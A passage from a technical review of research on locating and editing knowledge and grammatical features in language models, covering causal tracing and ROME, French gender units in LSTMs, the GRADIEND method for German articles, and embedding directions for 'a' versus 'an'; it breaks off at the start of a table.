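Changing a noun's embedding row is a special case of the same operation. Looking up a row is equivalent to multiplying the embedding matrix by a key with a 1 for that word and 0 everywhere else. These keys never overlap, so changing the row of *table* cannot affect how the model reads *lit* ("bed"). In a hidden layer, the keys of two subjects usually overlap, which makes it harder to edit one without affecting the other. In both cases, the experimenter changes what one key retrieves and then checks the model's behaviour.

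### Edits worked regardless of the traced layer

If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that were completed correctly by GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and used ROME to write a false answer into the same layers.

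Edits at layer 6, ROME's default, achieved 99% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability. The average was above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Yet tracing located many of the facts at other layers, including 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, so edits were very slightly less successful where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

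Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in success each factor could explain. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%.

The edits worked almost everywhere, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, tracing also added little on a harder measure, whether the false answer still appeared when the prompt was reworded. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in that measure, and tracing added just 2.4 percentage points. The finding also held for GPT-2 XL, for another set of facts, and for a different localisation method that sets internal values to zero. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where a link between tracing and editing success should have been easiest to find.

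Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. When the task was to erase or strengthen a fact, tracing results barely helped predict how well an edit would work. They helped most when the researchers trained the model to give the true answer despite noise in the subject's embeddings, but even then they explained only about 3 percentage points more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone.

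Their suggested explanation is that a model builds up information over many layers, and a strong edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. On this view, many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. They admit that this is puzzling, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers badly damages a transformer.

They do not conclude that tracing is useless, since it correctly pointed to the last token of the subject, where edits work better on average than at other tokens. They think tracing shows where a representation carries information as the model reads, not where a change would best alter the answer. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where information is stored.

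Wang and Veitch found that random components worked as well as selected ones for improving truthfulness, but only after they optimised their edits. With a simpler editing method, changing 16 selected attention heads out of 1,024 had worked much better than changing random ones. They then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of them each worked as well as training the whole model. A poor editing method can therefore make one location look special when many others would work too. The same could happen when comparing the embeddings and hidden layers of the French models if the chosen learning rate suited only one of the two.

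### A defence of localisation

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the localisation method is at fault. Causal tracing measures effects on the final answer, so it can pick out components that turn a fact into an answer while missing the ones that retrieve it. Changing the components it picks out may hide the fact without removing it.

They tested this with facts about which sport an athlete plays, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to predict the sport from the model's internal state after each layer, and chose the feed-forward layers where the probes' accuracy rose rapidly. They then trained the models to associate the athletes with different sports, updating either only those layers or only the components identified by tracing.

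The difference appeared in tests that went beyond the original prompt. In multiple-choice questions, edits to the lookup layers produced the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than the alternatives. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers came back after edits to the traced components, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. After edits to the traced components, the probes could still read almost all of the original sports from the early layers.

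This is good evidence that some locations are better than others for a lasting edit, but it supports causal tracing only weakly, since Guo and colleagues confirm that tracing often did no better than training the whole model. The relearning result also comes from a single task, because in their other tasks the old facts either returned too easily or did not return under any method.

Their relearning test would work well for French gender. Researchers could update the embedding matrix to teach the model the opposite gender for 20 nouns it knows, then retrain it on the correct gender of ten of them. The retraining would barely change the input rows of the other ten. If the model also returned to the correct gender for those ten, the original update must have relied largely on rows that all nouns share, such as those for adjectives. If it kept the opposite gender for them, the change was probably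 in their own rows.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, also criticise the idea that feed-forward layers store facts but defend the study of mechanisms. They applied the same methods to grammar in BERT and found one hidden unit associated with singular determiners, such as *this*, and another with plural ones, such as *these*. Switching off the plural unit made plural determiners less likely, but it had the same effect on *scattered*, which often occurs with plural nouns but doesn't require them. The units seemed to reflect which words occur together as well as grammatical number. Suppressing them reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form.

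Niu and colleagues also used ROME on GPT-2 XL to change the verb after *the authors* from *are* to *is*. The edited model still used the singular verb after *the authors* in a slightly different sentence, but it used *are* after *the pilots*. They see this as a sign that ROME changes associations between particular words, not knowledge of grammar. For gender, however, an experimenter wants the change to be limited to one noun.

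### Newer results

Researchers still use causal tracing to decide where to edit. *Moir* (2026), a method for editing knowledge across domains, selects the six neighbouring layers with the largest combined tracing effect in each model. Other recent work gives reasons for caution about using tracing this way.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. It compared causal tracing with two other localisation methods, one based on gradients and one that switches off feed-forward layers. All three methods ranked the layers similarly by importance, and tracing had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with the other two. In the model LLaDA, tracing also matched the layers where editing worked best, with a correlation of 0.98. In the model Dream, the correlation was only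 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effects had faded.

Even LLaDA's high correlation does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because Park and Jo compared averages over many facts, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact showed where to edit that fact. Tracing can identify the layer that is usually best to edit without helping with individual facts. The Dream results also show that localisation methods can agree with each other without identifying the best place to edit. Park and Jo chose their editing layers by testing them.

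Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, found that the layer to which a fact is traced can depend on the sentence's wording. In GPT-2 XL, tracing three sentences about the Eiffel Tower located its connection with Paris at layers 12, 16 and 20. They also used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany. Before the edit, the first word of *South Africa* became the top candidate at layer 42, but after it, *Germany* was already the top candidate at layer 24. The new answer apparently reached the output by a different route, so the edit reveals little about how the model had stored the original fact. These are single examples, but they fit Lampinen and McClelland's finding that embeddings learned from a few sentences did not resemble those from ordinary training.

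Which layers need updating may depend on whether a model is learning new words or new facts. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, taught Llama-3.1-8B both. They froze the original model and added small trainable matrices to its early, middle or late layers, or to all of them. With only the early layers trained, the model learned to connect invented words with existing concepts in 97.2% of cases, compared with 99.7% when all layers were trained. For new facts, training only the early layers gave 32.4% and only the late layers 52.1%, compared with 89.6% for all layers.

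It makes sense that words are easier to learn near the input, and training early layers worked better than training late ones in four of five models. But the embeddings stayed frozen and the model still learned the words' meanings, which counts against treating the embeddings as the only place for a new word. Applying those meanings in new kinds of sentence was harder. Accuracy was about 41% when training the early layers and 85% when training all the layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati warn that their results show where training works well, not that the layers store information in isolation.

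### From facts to gender

The main lesson of the editing experiments also applies to gender. Hase and colleagues could detect the mismatch because they edited many layers and had a separate estimate of where each fact was stored. Sukumaran and colleagues updated only the embedding layer, so their experiment cannot show whether that layer is a better place to update than any other. They also had no separate estimate of where the models stored the gender of *table*.

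Overriding is less of a concern for the new French nouns. ROME changed facts that the model already had, whereas the new nouns started halfway between the genders, so there was little to override. This makes the few-shot result easier to interpret, but weaker evidence about ordinary nouns. Changing the gender of *table* would be closer to fact editing, and success would raise the same question of whether the new row had replaced the stored gender or overridden information in the hidden layers.

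The location that tracing found for facts probably doesn't apply to the gender of French nouns. *Space Needle* consists of several tokens, and none of their embedding rows identifies the building on its own. The model has to combine the tokens before it can retrieve a fact about the whole name, so it makes sense for lookup to happen in a hidden layer at the last token. A French noun in these models is one token, so its embedding row could already contain its gender.

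Causal tracing would not show whether a noun's embedding row contains its gender. The method corrupts the subject's embeddings, and if the subject is a single-token noun, restoring its embedding reproduces the clean run. The model would then choose the right adjective whether the row contained the gender or only identified the noun, with the gender stored in the hidden layers.

Gender does have one practical advantage over facts, because the effects of changing it are easier to test. Niu and colleagues found that a model edited to name Rome as Canada's capital still completed *Ottawa is the capital of* with *Canada*. A changed fact should alter many related answers like this one, too many to test. A noun's gender affects only a few kinds of agreeing word, so a researcher could test nearly all the effects of changing it. This would allow a more complete comparison between an update to the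 embeddings and updates to single hidden layers than is possible with facts.

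## Gender found in hidden units and in whole-network gradients

Two research groups have looked for gender outside the embedding layer. In a 2025 study, Sukumaran and colleagues switched off the hidden units of French LSTMs one at a time to find which ones gender agreement depends on. Drechsel and colleagues calculated how the weights throughout a model would have to change for it to choose a different German article.

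### Switching off one unit at a time

Each French LSTM had 1,300 hidden units to test, 650 in each layer. In the simplest test sentences, an adjective or participle closely followed the noun, as in *la robe est bleue* ("the dress is blue"). Other sentences had up to 11 words between the noun and the adjective or participle, or a second noun that could mislead the model, as in *la robe avec le sac est bleue* ("the dress with the bag is blue"), where *sac* is masculine.

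Sukumaran and colleagues flagged a unit if removing it lowered accuracy to more than three standard deviations below the average. If the scores followed a normal distribution, one or two of the 1,300 units would fall that low by chance in each construction. The size of the effects is more convincing, since removing a single unit lowered performance by over 40% in some constructions with a misleading noun. The same few units also mattered in many constructions.

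The researchers report between one and five critical units per model, though their breakdown by model lists at most three. They studied one untied model in detail:

| Unit | What its removal damages | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| 1098 | gender agreement with singular and plural nouns | carries gender |
| 870 | gender agreement with plural nouns | carries the gender of plural nouns |
| 958 | agreement over long distances or past another noun | tracks sentence structure |

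Units 1098 and 870 responded at the noun and kept its gender until the agreeing word. Their activity formed separate clusters for feminine and masculine nouns. The activity of unit 958 and of a randomly chosen unit separated much less by gender.

Three of the models had a single critical unit for gender, which served both singular and plural nouns. Three others had one unit for the gender of singular nouns and another for the gender of plural nouns. So networks with the same design, trained on the same kind of text, can differ in whether they represent gender as one category or split it by number.

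In the singular sentences, the article *la* already reveals the gender, so a unit could be carrying the article's gender rather than the noun's. Because the plural article *les* is the same for both genders, the plural sentences are better evidence that hidden units receive gender from the noun.

### Why feminine agreement suffers more

Feminine agreement suffered more damage than masculine agreement. Sukumaran and colleagues explain this by the masculine default that Jumelet and colleagues had found in an English LSTM. A model that writes masculine forms by default needs to recognise only the feminine nouns.

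A small example shows why removing a unit would then affect only one gender. Let *M* be the score of *bleue* minus the score of *bleu*. In a network with a default, *M* = 2*u* − 1, where the unit *u* is 1 after a feminine noun and 0 after a masculine one. In a network without a default, *M* = *u*, where *u* is +1 after a feminine noun and −1 after a masculine one.

| Network | Feminine noun | Masculine noun |
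|---|---|---|
| Default, unit on | +1, *bleue* | −1, *bleu* |
| Default, unit off | −1, *bleu* (wrong) | −1, *bleu* |
| No default, unit on | +1, *bleue* | −1, *bleu* |
| No default, unit off | 0, a tie | 0, a tie |

The French results resemble those of the network with a default. Sukumaran and colleagues also suggest that masculine gender may be spread over many units, so that losing any one unit would not erase it. These explanations cannot be distinguished by accuracy, because a model that always writes *bleu* gets every masculine noun right.

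Giving the damaged model a noun with no clear gender could separate these explanations. If the default is responsible, the model should prefer *bleu* as strongly after this noun as after *sac*. If other units are still recognising masculine nouns, the preference should be stronger after *sac*. The default is unlikely to explain every case, since some of the critical units showed a preference for masculine nouns.

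The asymmetry may also depend on what replaces the unit's value. Switching off a unit usually means setting it to zero. If masculine nouns already leave it near zero, the rest of the network will then process every noun as masculine. Replacing the value with its average over many sentences, 0.5 in the first network above, would produce a tie for nouns of both genders.

The same default may contribute to the masculine bias in few-shot learning, which appeared only when the test used adjectives or participles. The 2025 study tested both, but not *lequel* and *laquelle*. If the default is limited to adjectives and participles, removing the gender units should damage the choice between *lequel* and *laquelle* about equally for both genders.

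### From the embedding to the adjective

Finding gender in hidden units may seem to conflict with teaching gender through embeddings, but the two results fit together. An LSTM unit updates its memory *c* at each word:

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{c}_t$$

Here $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new value, and $f_t$ and $i_t$ are the gates that scale the old memory and the new value. To carry gender, the unit has to add a value that depends on gender when it reaches the noun, then keep that value through the words that follow. If $f_t$ stays at 0.95, 74% of the value is left after six words, but if it stays at 0.8, only 26% is left.

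After an embedding-only update, the new noun's embedding can set the gender unit to its feminine value, as the embedding of a known feminine noun does. The frozen unit then carries that value to the adjective.

The embedding matrix may also be involved at the other end. All the critical units that the researchers list have numbers above 650. If they numbered the units layer by layer, these units are all in the second layer, whose output is the final state *h*. Removing unit *k* then takes this amount away from the score of *bleue* relative to *bleu*:

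$$h_k\,(V_{\textit{bleue},k} - V_{\textit{bleu},k})$$

The two values of *V* come from the output rows for *bleue* and *bleu*, which in a tied model are also the words' embeddings. Apart from its effect on later states, a unit can therefore be critical only if the rows for feminine and masculine words differ in the entry for that unit. So in a tied model, part of what looks like a property of the hidden layer is a property of the embedding matrix.

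A direct test would combine the two French experiments. Researchers could teach an LSTM a new feminine noun by changing only the embeddings, then switch off the network's gender units. If agreement with the new noun suffered as much as agreement with *robe*, that would mean agreement with both nouns depends on the same units. Studdiford and Misra ran a similar test for number, using directions in the hidden layers instead of single units.

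### Why ablation does not show storage

Unit 1098 holds one value at a time, which depends on the noun in the current sentence. The model therefore stores the fact that *robe* is feminine and *sac* masculine elsewhere, either in the embeddings of these nouns or in the weights between the embeddings and the unit. Removing the unit would damage agreement in either case.

Removing one unit at a time can also miss many of the units involved. If 50 units each carry a little information about gender, removing any one changes almost nothing, and the same is true if another unit can take over for the one removed. The one to five critical units may therefore be a small part of those involved. Sukumaran and colleagues compare the gender units to "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each respond to one particular person or thing, but note that such units can exist alongside information spread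 over many others. Switching off groups of units would show how much the single-unit tests missed.

### How GRADIEND turns a gradient into one number

The table gives the singular forms of the German definite article. Case marks a noun's role in the sentence.

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
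| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

The twelve combinations share only six forms. *Der*, for example, is the article for a masculine subject and for a feminine noun in the dative or genitive. Drechsel and colleagues used this ambiguity to ask whether models choose articles by gender and case or have memorised which articles tend to occur in which contexts.

Their method, GRADIEND, comes from Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, who developed it to study and change social biases, such as a model's choice between *he* and *she*. To learn the change from *der* to *die* for nominative nouns, the method works as follows:

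1. Hide the article in a sentence such as *Der Algorithmus analysiert die Struktur* ("The algorithm analyses the structure"), where *der* is correct.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss twice, first with *der* as the right answer and then with *die*. Each gradient has one number for every weight included.
3. Use an encoder to compress the gradient for *die* into a single number *z* between −1 and 1.
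4. Use a decoder to expand *z* into a full list of changes, and train both parts until this list matches the gradient for *der* minus the gradient for *die*.
5. Set *z* to the value that stands for the change from *der* to *die*, and add the decoded list, multiplied by a step size α, to the model's weights.

In symbols, with *g* for a gradient and *w* and *b* for what the method learns:

$$z = \tanh(w_e \cdot g_{\textit{die}} + b_e), \qquad z\,w_d + b_d \approx g_{\textit{der}} - g_{\textit{die}}$$

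The encoder takes as input the gradient for the wrong article because the models often assign the right one such a high probability that its gradient is almost zero. Training also includes feminine nouns, for which the article changes from *die* to *der*, so that *z* separates the two directions. For the other ten combinations of gender and case, the researchers use the correct article both times, so the difference is zero, which trains the method to produce no change.

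The difference between the two gradients has a simple meaning. The sum in the softmax formula is the same for both articles, so it cancels out:

$$g_{\textit{der}} - g_{\textit{die}} = \nabla\big(\log p(\textit{die}) - \log p(\textit{der})\big) = \nabla\,(s_{\textit{die}} - s_{\textit{der}})$$

Here *s* is an article's score. Adding a small multiple of this difference to the weights therefore raises the score of *die* relative to *der*. In BERT-base, Drechsel and Herbold used a single learned direction to raise the average probability of female first names in 500 stereotyped sentences from 41% to 95%, while the model's accuracy on neutral text fell only from 49.6% to 49.0%.

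### How far the German changes spread

Drechsel and colleagues tested four German and two multilingual models, with 109 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They trained GRADIEND on 19 pairs of gender and case combinations, and for each pair used the largest effect that kept at least 99% of the model's performance on text without articles.

The study compared three possible patterns. If the model handles each combination of gender and case separately, a change from *der* to *die* learned from nominative nouns should affect only those nouns. If it has a general rule for gender, the change should carry over to the other cases in the appropriate form. If it links articles by their form alone, *die* should become more likely wherever *der* is correct, including before feminine nouns in the dative and genitive, where there is no grammatical reason for the article to change.

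The table shows how much the probability of *die* rose, in percentage points, after the models learned the change from masculine and feminine nouns in the nominative.

| Model | Masculine nominative (trained) | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive | Text without articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| GBERT | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| ModernGBERT | 10.67 | 7.28 | 3.09 | 1.26 |
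| EuroBERT | 7.36 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| GermanGPT-2 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In every model, the rise was largest for the trained combination, but it was also statistically significant for the other two, even where it rounds to zero. Spillover varied widely. The rise for feminine dative nouns was about two thirds of the rise for the trained nouns in ModernGBERT, but about 7% in EuroBERT. Across all the combinations, Drechsel and colleagues found that some effects followed grammar and others followed the form of the article.

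The researchers tentatively suggest that larger models may memorise less, because LLaMA showed less spillover. This is weak evidence, since LLaMA was the only model of its size. LLaMA also reads from left to right, so it cannot see a noun before choosing its article. The researchers therefore added a small classifier that reads the words after the gap, but they admit it was not very accurate.

The researchers used software to label the sentences by gender and case, and 83% of the labels were correct when they checked 20 examples of each combination. Most errors only added noise, but for *des* the software often confused masculine and neuter nouns, which would make the masculine and neuter combinations look more alike than they are.

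### Whether the update included the embeddings

Whether spillover is evidence about the hidden layers alone depends on which weights GRADIEND changes. In the original method, Drechsel and Herbold included the embeddings and the attention and feed-forward weights of every layer. They left out only the prediction head, the last part of the model, so that the changes would affect more than the final choice of word. In the German study, Drechsel and colleagues refer only to "selected model parameters". They probably selected the same weights, including the embeddings, but they do not say so. They also do not report how the most affected weights were divided between the embeddings and the hidden layers.

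Including the embeddings could cause spillover in a model with tied weights, such as BERT. The rest of the prediction head stays fixed, but the rows for *der* and *die* could still change because they are also used for output. The output part of the change moves the row for *die* towards the model's state at the gap and the row for *der* away from it by the same amount. This makes *die* more likely in any sentence that produces a similar state, whatever the noun's gender and case.

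The German spillover differs from the change to the French article *le*, which may have occurred only because the transformer gave *le* a high probability in the learning sentences. GRADIEND excludes that effect because it subtracts two gradients that come from the same sentence and the same probabilities, which cancels the output part for every word except the two articles. The spillover also changed the models' predictions, whereas the change to *le* could not have affected the French accuracies. A closer French parallel would be a general shift towards feminine forms, which the few-shot experiment did not measure.

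### Does shared use of weights mean memorisation?

Drechsel and colleagues also compared which weights each change affected most. For each pair of combinations, they took the 1,000 weights with the largest values in the decoder. When two pairs involved the same two articles, these sets overlapped heavily. The highest overlap in each group averaged 75% to 90% across the six models. In a control group of four pairs, formed from combinations with four different articles (*die*, *der*, *das* and *dem*), it averaged 38.9%. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *The GRADIEND Python Package*, found the same tendency in multilingual BERT.

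Even the control group shared many more weights than chance would predict. Two random sets of 1,000 from GermanBERT's 109 million weights would share about 0.01 weights on average, but the highest overlap in its control group was 274. Any change of article therefore seems to involve some of the same weights.

The control group also contains pairs that make the same grammatical change with different articles. Changing feminine to neuter replaces *die* with *das* in the accusative and *der* with *dem* in the dative. If the most affected weights represented gender independently of the articles, the weights for these two replacements should have overlapped strongly. The lower overlap suggests that the weights correspond more to the articles' forms than to their grammar. Drechsel and colleagues treat the overlaps as part of their evidence for memorisation.

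However, a network with a perfect rule could show the same overlap and spillover. Suppose a network has one unit for each of the twelve combinations, and each unit is active only when its combination occurs. An article's score is the weight from the active unit plus the article's bias, which counts in every sentence. Raising *die* over *der* for masculine nominative nouns changes four numbers:

- the weight from the masculine nominative unit to *die*
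- the weight from the same unit to *der*
- the bias of *die*
- the bias of *der*

The same change for feminine dative nouns involves two different weights but the same two biases, so half of the changed numbers overlap. The first change also shifts the feminine dative choice half as much as the masculine nominative one. The network still identifies gender and case perfectly and uses no memorised phrases. In a real model, the rows for *der* and *die*, and the late layers that prepare the final state, could act like these biases.

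Training GRADIEND to produce no change for the other combinations does not prevent this, because it teaches the encoder to give them a value near zero but does not limit how the finished update affects them.

High overlap could be evidence against some forms of memorisation. If a model had memorised separately which article goes with each noun or phrase, changing the article in one context should involve weights that other contexts do not use. The broad effects suggest that the model uses shared weights to choose between the two articles. The results rule out a model that keeps each combination of gender and case entirely separate, but a model can share weights between combinations and still follow a rule.

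A better test of memorisation would train and test on different nouns. Researchers could train GRADIEND on sentences with half of the masculine nouns, then test the update on the other half. If the unseen nouns changed as much as the trained ones, and much more than feminine dative nouns, the update would depend on gender and case. If they changed no more than the feminine dative nouns, it would depend only on the form of the article. Drechsel and Herbold already used such a split for positive and negative adjectives in their package paper. The encoder separated the two classes clearly for the adjectives it was trained on, and more weakly for a small set of new ones.

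### Gender features shared between languages

Other research suggests that multilingual models do have general representations of grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders on Llama 3 and Aya-23. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They examined grammatical concepts including masculine gender, and for most of these concepts they found several features that nearly all the languages shared.

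A feature that works in many languages can't be just a record of German phrases. But the number of languages that used a feature roughly followed a power law, so only a few features were widely shared, and many mattered in just a few languages. A model could therefore have both a general representation of gender and associations specific to German, which would fit the mixed effects that Drechsel and colleagues found.

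Multilingual BERT also seems to represent gender in a way that carries over between languages. Schröter and Basirat (2025), in *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to predict a noun's gender from the model's internal state in one language, then tested them in another. They used seven languages, including German, Italian and Arabic but not French, and measured how much the state *X* reduced uncertainty about the gender *Y*:

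$$I(Y; X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty when only the overall frequencies of the genders are known, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the classifier's remaining uncertainty. Gender information transferred best between languages with similar gender categories. Classifiers trained on German or Russian provided nearly as much information about Italian nouns as about nouns in their own language. Danish, which distinguishes common and neuter gender, transferred poorly. Arabic transferred fairly well to Beja, which was not in the model's training data.

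Schröter and Basirat found less information about gender in the embedding layer than in the layers above it, with a peak between layers 9 and 11 of 12. This seems to be evidence that gender is not stored mainly in the embeddings, but there are two other reasons to expect this result.

Multilingual BERT splits many nouns into pieces, so there may be no single embedding row that identifies the noun. Its hidden layers can also combine the noun with the words around it. In the upper layers, the state at the Italian noun *mela* ("apple") can contain information from the feminine article in *la mela*. A classifier could then read the gender correctly even if the model had not stored the gender of *mela* itself. Testing in another language does not remove this problem, because a shared feminine feature could also come from the articles and adjectives in that language.

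For some languages, even the lower layers contained a lot of information about gender. For Italian, the average was 0.82 in the lower half of the model and 0.88 in the upper half. If these figures are in bits, the maximum for Italian is about 1. The lower half includes the embeddings and the first six hidden layers, so its average does not show how much information the embeddings contain by themselves.

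The French models from the few-shot experiment would allow a clearer comparison, because each noun has one embedding row. Researchers could train one classifier on the rows of known nouns and another on the hidden states after the same nouns, each preceded by the gender-neutral phrase *je ne vois pas de* ("I don't see a"). If the hidden states still gave better predictions for nouns that neither classifier had seen, the hidden layers would be adding gender information or making the information in the embeddings easier for a classifier to extract.

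## Writing a feature directly into a new word's embedding

In the experiments so far, researchers trained the new word's embedding and then worked out what it contained. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, instead found a feature in the embeddings of known words, wrote a chosen amount of it into the embeddings of artificial words, and watched how the model's behaviour changed.

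The feature determines whether a word takes *a* or *an*. English speakers choose the article by the first sound of the next word, not its first letter, so they say *an hour* and *a university*. A language model trained on text receives no audio of these words. Kim and Lee tested three models with tied embeddings: the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, and the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

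### A direction for vowel-initial words

Kim and Lee searched English Wikipedia for tokens that follow *a* or *an*. They kept those that occurred there at least 30 times and followed the same article at least 95% of the time. They then used that article to label each token as vowel-initial or consonant-initial. These models split rarer words into pieces, but only the first piece matters here because it contains the first sound.

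They then trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in an embedding by a learned weight and adds the products. The weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction *d*. An embedding's component along *d*, written *e* · *d*, is higher for vowel-initial words.

Since spelling usually matches sound, such a classifier might only detect first letters. Kim and Lee therefore trained it on words where the first letter matches the sound, such as *apple* and *banana*, and tested it on exceptions such as *hour* and *university*, where the first letter suggests the wrong article. It correctly classified all 41 exceptions for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen (missing *heir* and *honors*) and 49 of 50 for Gemma.

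This rules out spelling but does not show that the direction represents sound. The labels came from the articles, and even a model that represented nothing about pronunciation could develop this difference in a tied matrix by learning to predict words after *an*, as with French nouns after *la*. "Takes *an*" describes the direction as well as "begins with a vowel sound" does. Either way, the row contains information about which article fits the word.

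### What is left after removing the direction

The same information might also lie along other directions. To check, Kim and Lee removed each embedding's component along *d*:

$$e' = e - (e \cdot d)\,d$$

They then trained a second classifier on what remained. The table gives its accuracy on training words held out in turn.

| Model | First classifier | Second classifier, after removal | Chance |
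|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 99.9% | 40.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen | 99.9% | 38.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma | 99.9% | 51.7% | 56.9% |

Consonant-initial words outnumber vowel-initial ones by about four to one, so chance is not 50%. Kim and Lee estimated the chance level by shuffling the labels 200 times.

The second classifier did worse than chance, probably because of the procedure. Kim and Lee had fitted *d* on all the training words, so removing it roughly eliminated the difference between the two groups across the whole set. Any difference left in the part used to train the classifier then tends to be matched by an opposite difference in the held-out part.

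A small neural network can find patterns that a linear classifier misses, but its accuracy on the exceptions, averaged over the two classes, also fell, from 98–100% to 49–54%. The distinction therefore lies almost entirely along one direction in these embeddings.

### Artificial words that differ in one respect

A classifier can read information that the model itself ignores. To find out whether the models use *d*, Kim and Lee built artificial words in three steps:

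1. Draw a random embedding *z* from a normal distribution with the same average and covariance as the embeddings of real words. The covariance describes how the numbers in an embedding vary together.
2. Remove its component along *d*.
3. Add back a chosen amount α of *d*.

$$\tilde{z} = z - (z \cdot d)\,d, \qquad z(\alpha) = \tilde{z} + \alpha d$$

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, *d* is (0.6, 0.8), and the random embedding is (1.0, 0.5). The embedding's component along *d* is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so removing it leaves (0.4, −0.3). Adding α*d* then gives (1.6, 1.3) for α = 2 and (−0.2, −1.1) for α = −1, and these two embeddings differ only in their component along *d*.

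Kim and Lee drew 500 random embeddings and gave each one 30 values of α, from below the average for consonant-initial words to above the average for vowel-initial ones. The random embeddings lay about as far from the average word as real words do, but their cosine similarity to the nearest word in the vocabulary averaged only 0.17 to 0.24, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for real words. The model was therefore unlikely to choose an artificial word's article based on its similarity to one known word, a concern Kim and Smolensky raised about trained embeddings.

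The model had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a [new word]" into English, starting from the words *I saw*. Chinese does not distinguish *a* from *an*, so the model could only use the new word's embedding to choose between them.

In all three models, the choice between *a* and *an* followed α. At the average value for consonant-initial words, nearly all the artificial words got *a*. At the average value for vowel-initial words, most got *an*, but the models preferred it by a smaller margin. Kim and Lee attribute this bias towards *a* to its greater frequency in English.

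Other models also favor *a* over *an*. *We found an neuron in GPT-2* identifies a single neuron in GPT-2 Large that is crucial for predicting *an*, and reports that the model predicts *an* too rarely. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as *Someone who handles financial records is*, which should continue with *an accountant*. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose *a*. This preference for *a* resembles the masculine default in French.

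The feature must shift the relative probabilities of *a* and *an* through the new word's input row and the frozen layers that process it. Because the embeddings are tied, the same row also affects the new word's output score, but changing that score leaves the ratio between the probabilities of *a* and *an* unchanged.

### Choosing the article before writing the noun

In the translation test, the model has already read the new word when it chooses the article, but in ordinary English text it has to choose before the noun appears. Kim and Lee hypothesised that the model predicts the noun and picks the article to match.

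They tested this with FutureLens, a 2023 method that looks for later words in a model's current state. For each layer, they trained a linear map from the state just before the article to the final state one word later, which the model uses to predict the word after the article. In the late layers, the map's five most likely words included the actual next word in up to about 90% of cases. The method was much less accurate at random places in the text.

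Kim and Lee kept only passages where the model's top prediction was correct for both the article and the next word, so the 90% applies to fairly predictable text. They selected the random comparison passages the same way.

Next, they used the map in reverse to carry *d* back to the position before the article, which gave a steering direction there. They took 1,000 passages where the model predicted *a* and 1,000 where it predicted *an*, and replaced the state's component along the steering direction with the average for the other article. At the best layer, this flipped the prediction in 84–90% of cases, depending on the model. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with untied embeddings, it did so in 86% of cases.

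Steering shows that this direction strongly affects the article. The evidence that it acts as a forecast of the noun is weaker, because the flips occurred only in the last layers, such as layer 78 of 80 in the large Llama model, where the choice of article may already be fixed. A state that is about to produce *an* also predicts that a vowel-initial word will follow, so the map could have learned the choice of article instead, and steering would then change that choice directly. Measuring how closely the steering direction matches the difference between the output rows of *a* and *an* would help distinguish the two explanations.

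Hanna and Ameisen provide separate evidence for forecasting. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate a model's feed-forward layers. Just before the article in the *accountant* sentence, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 had active features for accountants and for producing the word *accountant*. Across the sentences they tested, switching off such features made the correct article less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely. Both effects occurred almost only when the correct article was *an*.

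Kim and Lee then froze the model's other features, so that the features for the coming word could act only directly on the output. The effects became much weaker, so those features seem to work largely through later features that promote *a* or *an*. This only partly explains how the later layers make the choice, and Kim and Lee say that their experiments do not identify the exact computations.

The two studies' findings on small models conflict less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen found that only models with at least 14 billion parameters reliably chose *an*, whereas Kim and Lee's main models had 1 to 3 billion. But Kim and Lee's translation prompt supplied the noun, and their forecasting test used only passages where the model had already predicted the right article.

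### Four other languages

Kim and Lee repeated the test with artificial words in four languages, finding a new direction for each.

| Language | Forms | What decides between them | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
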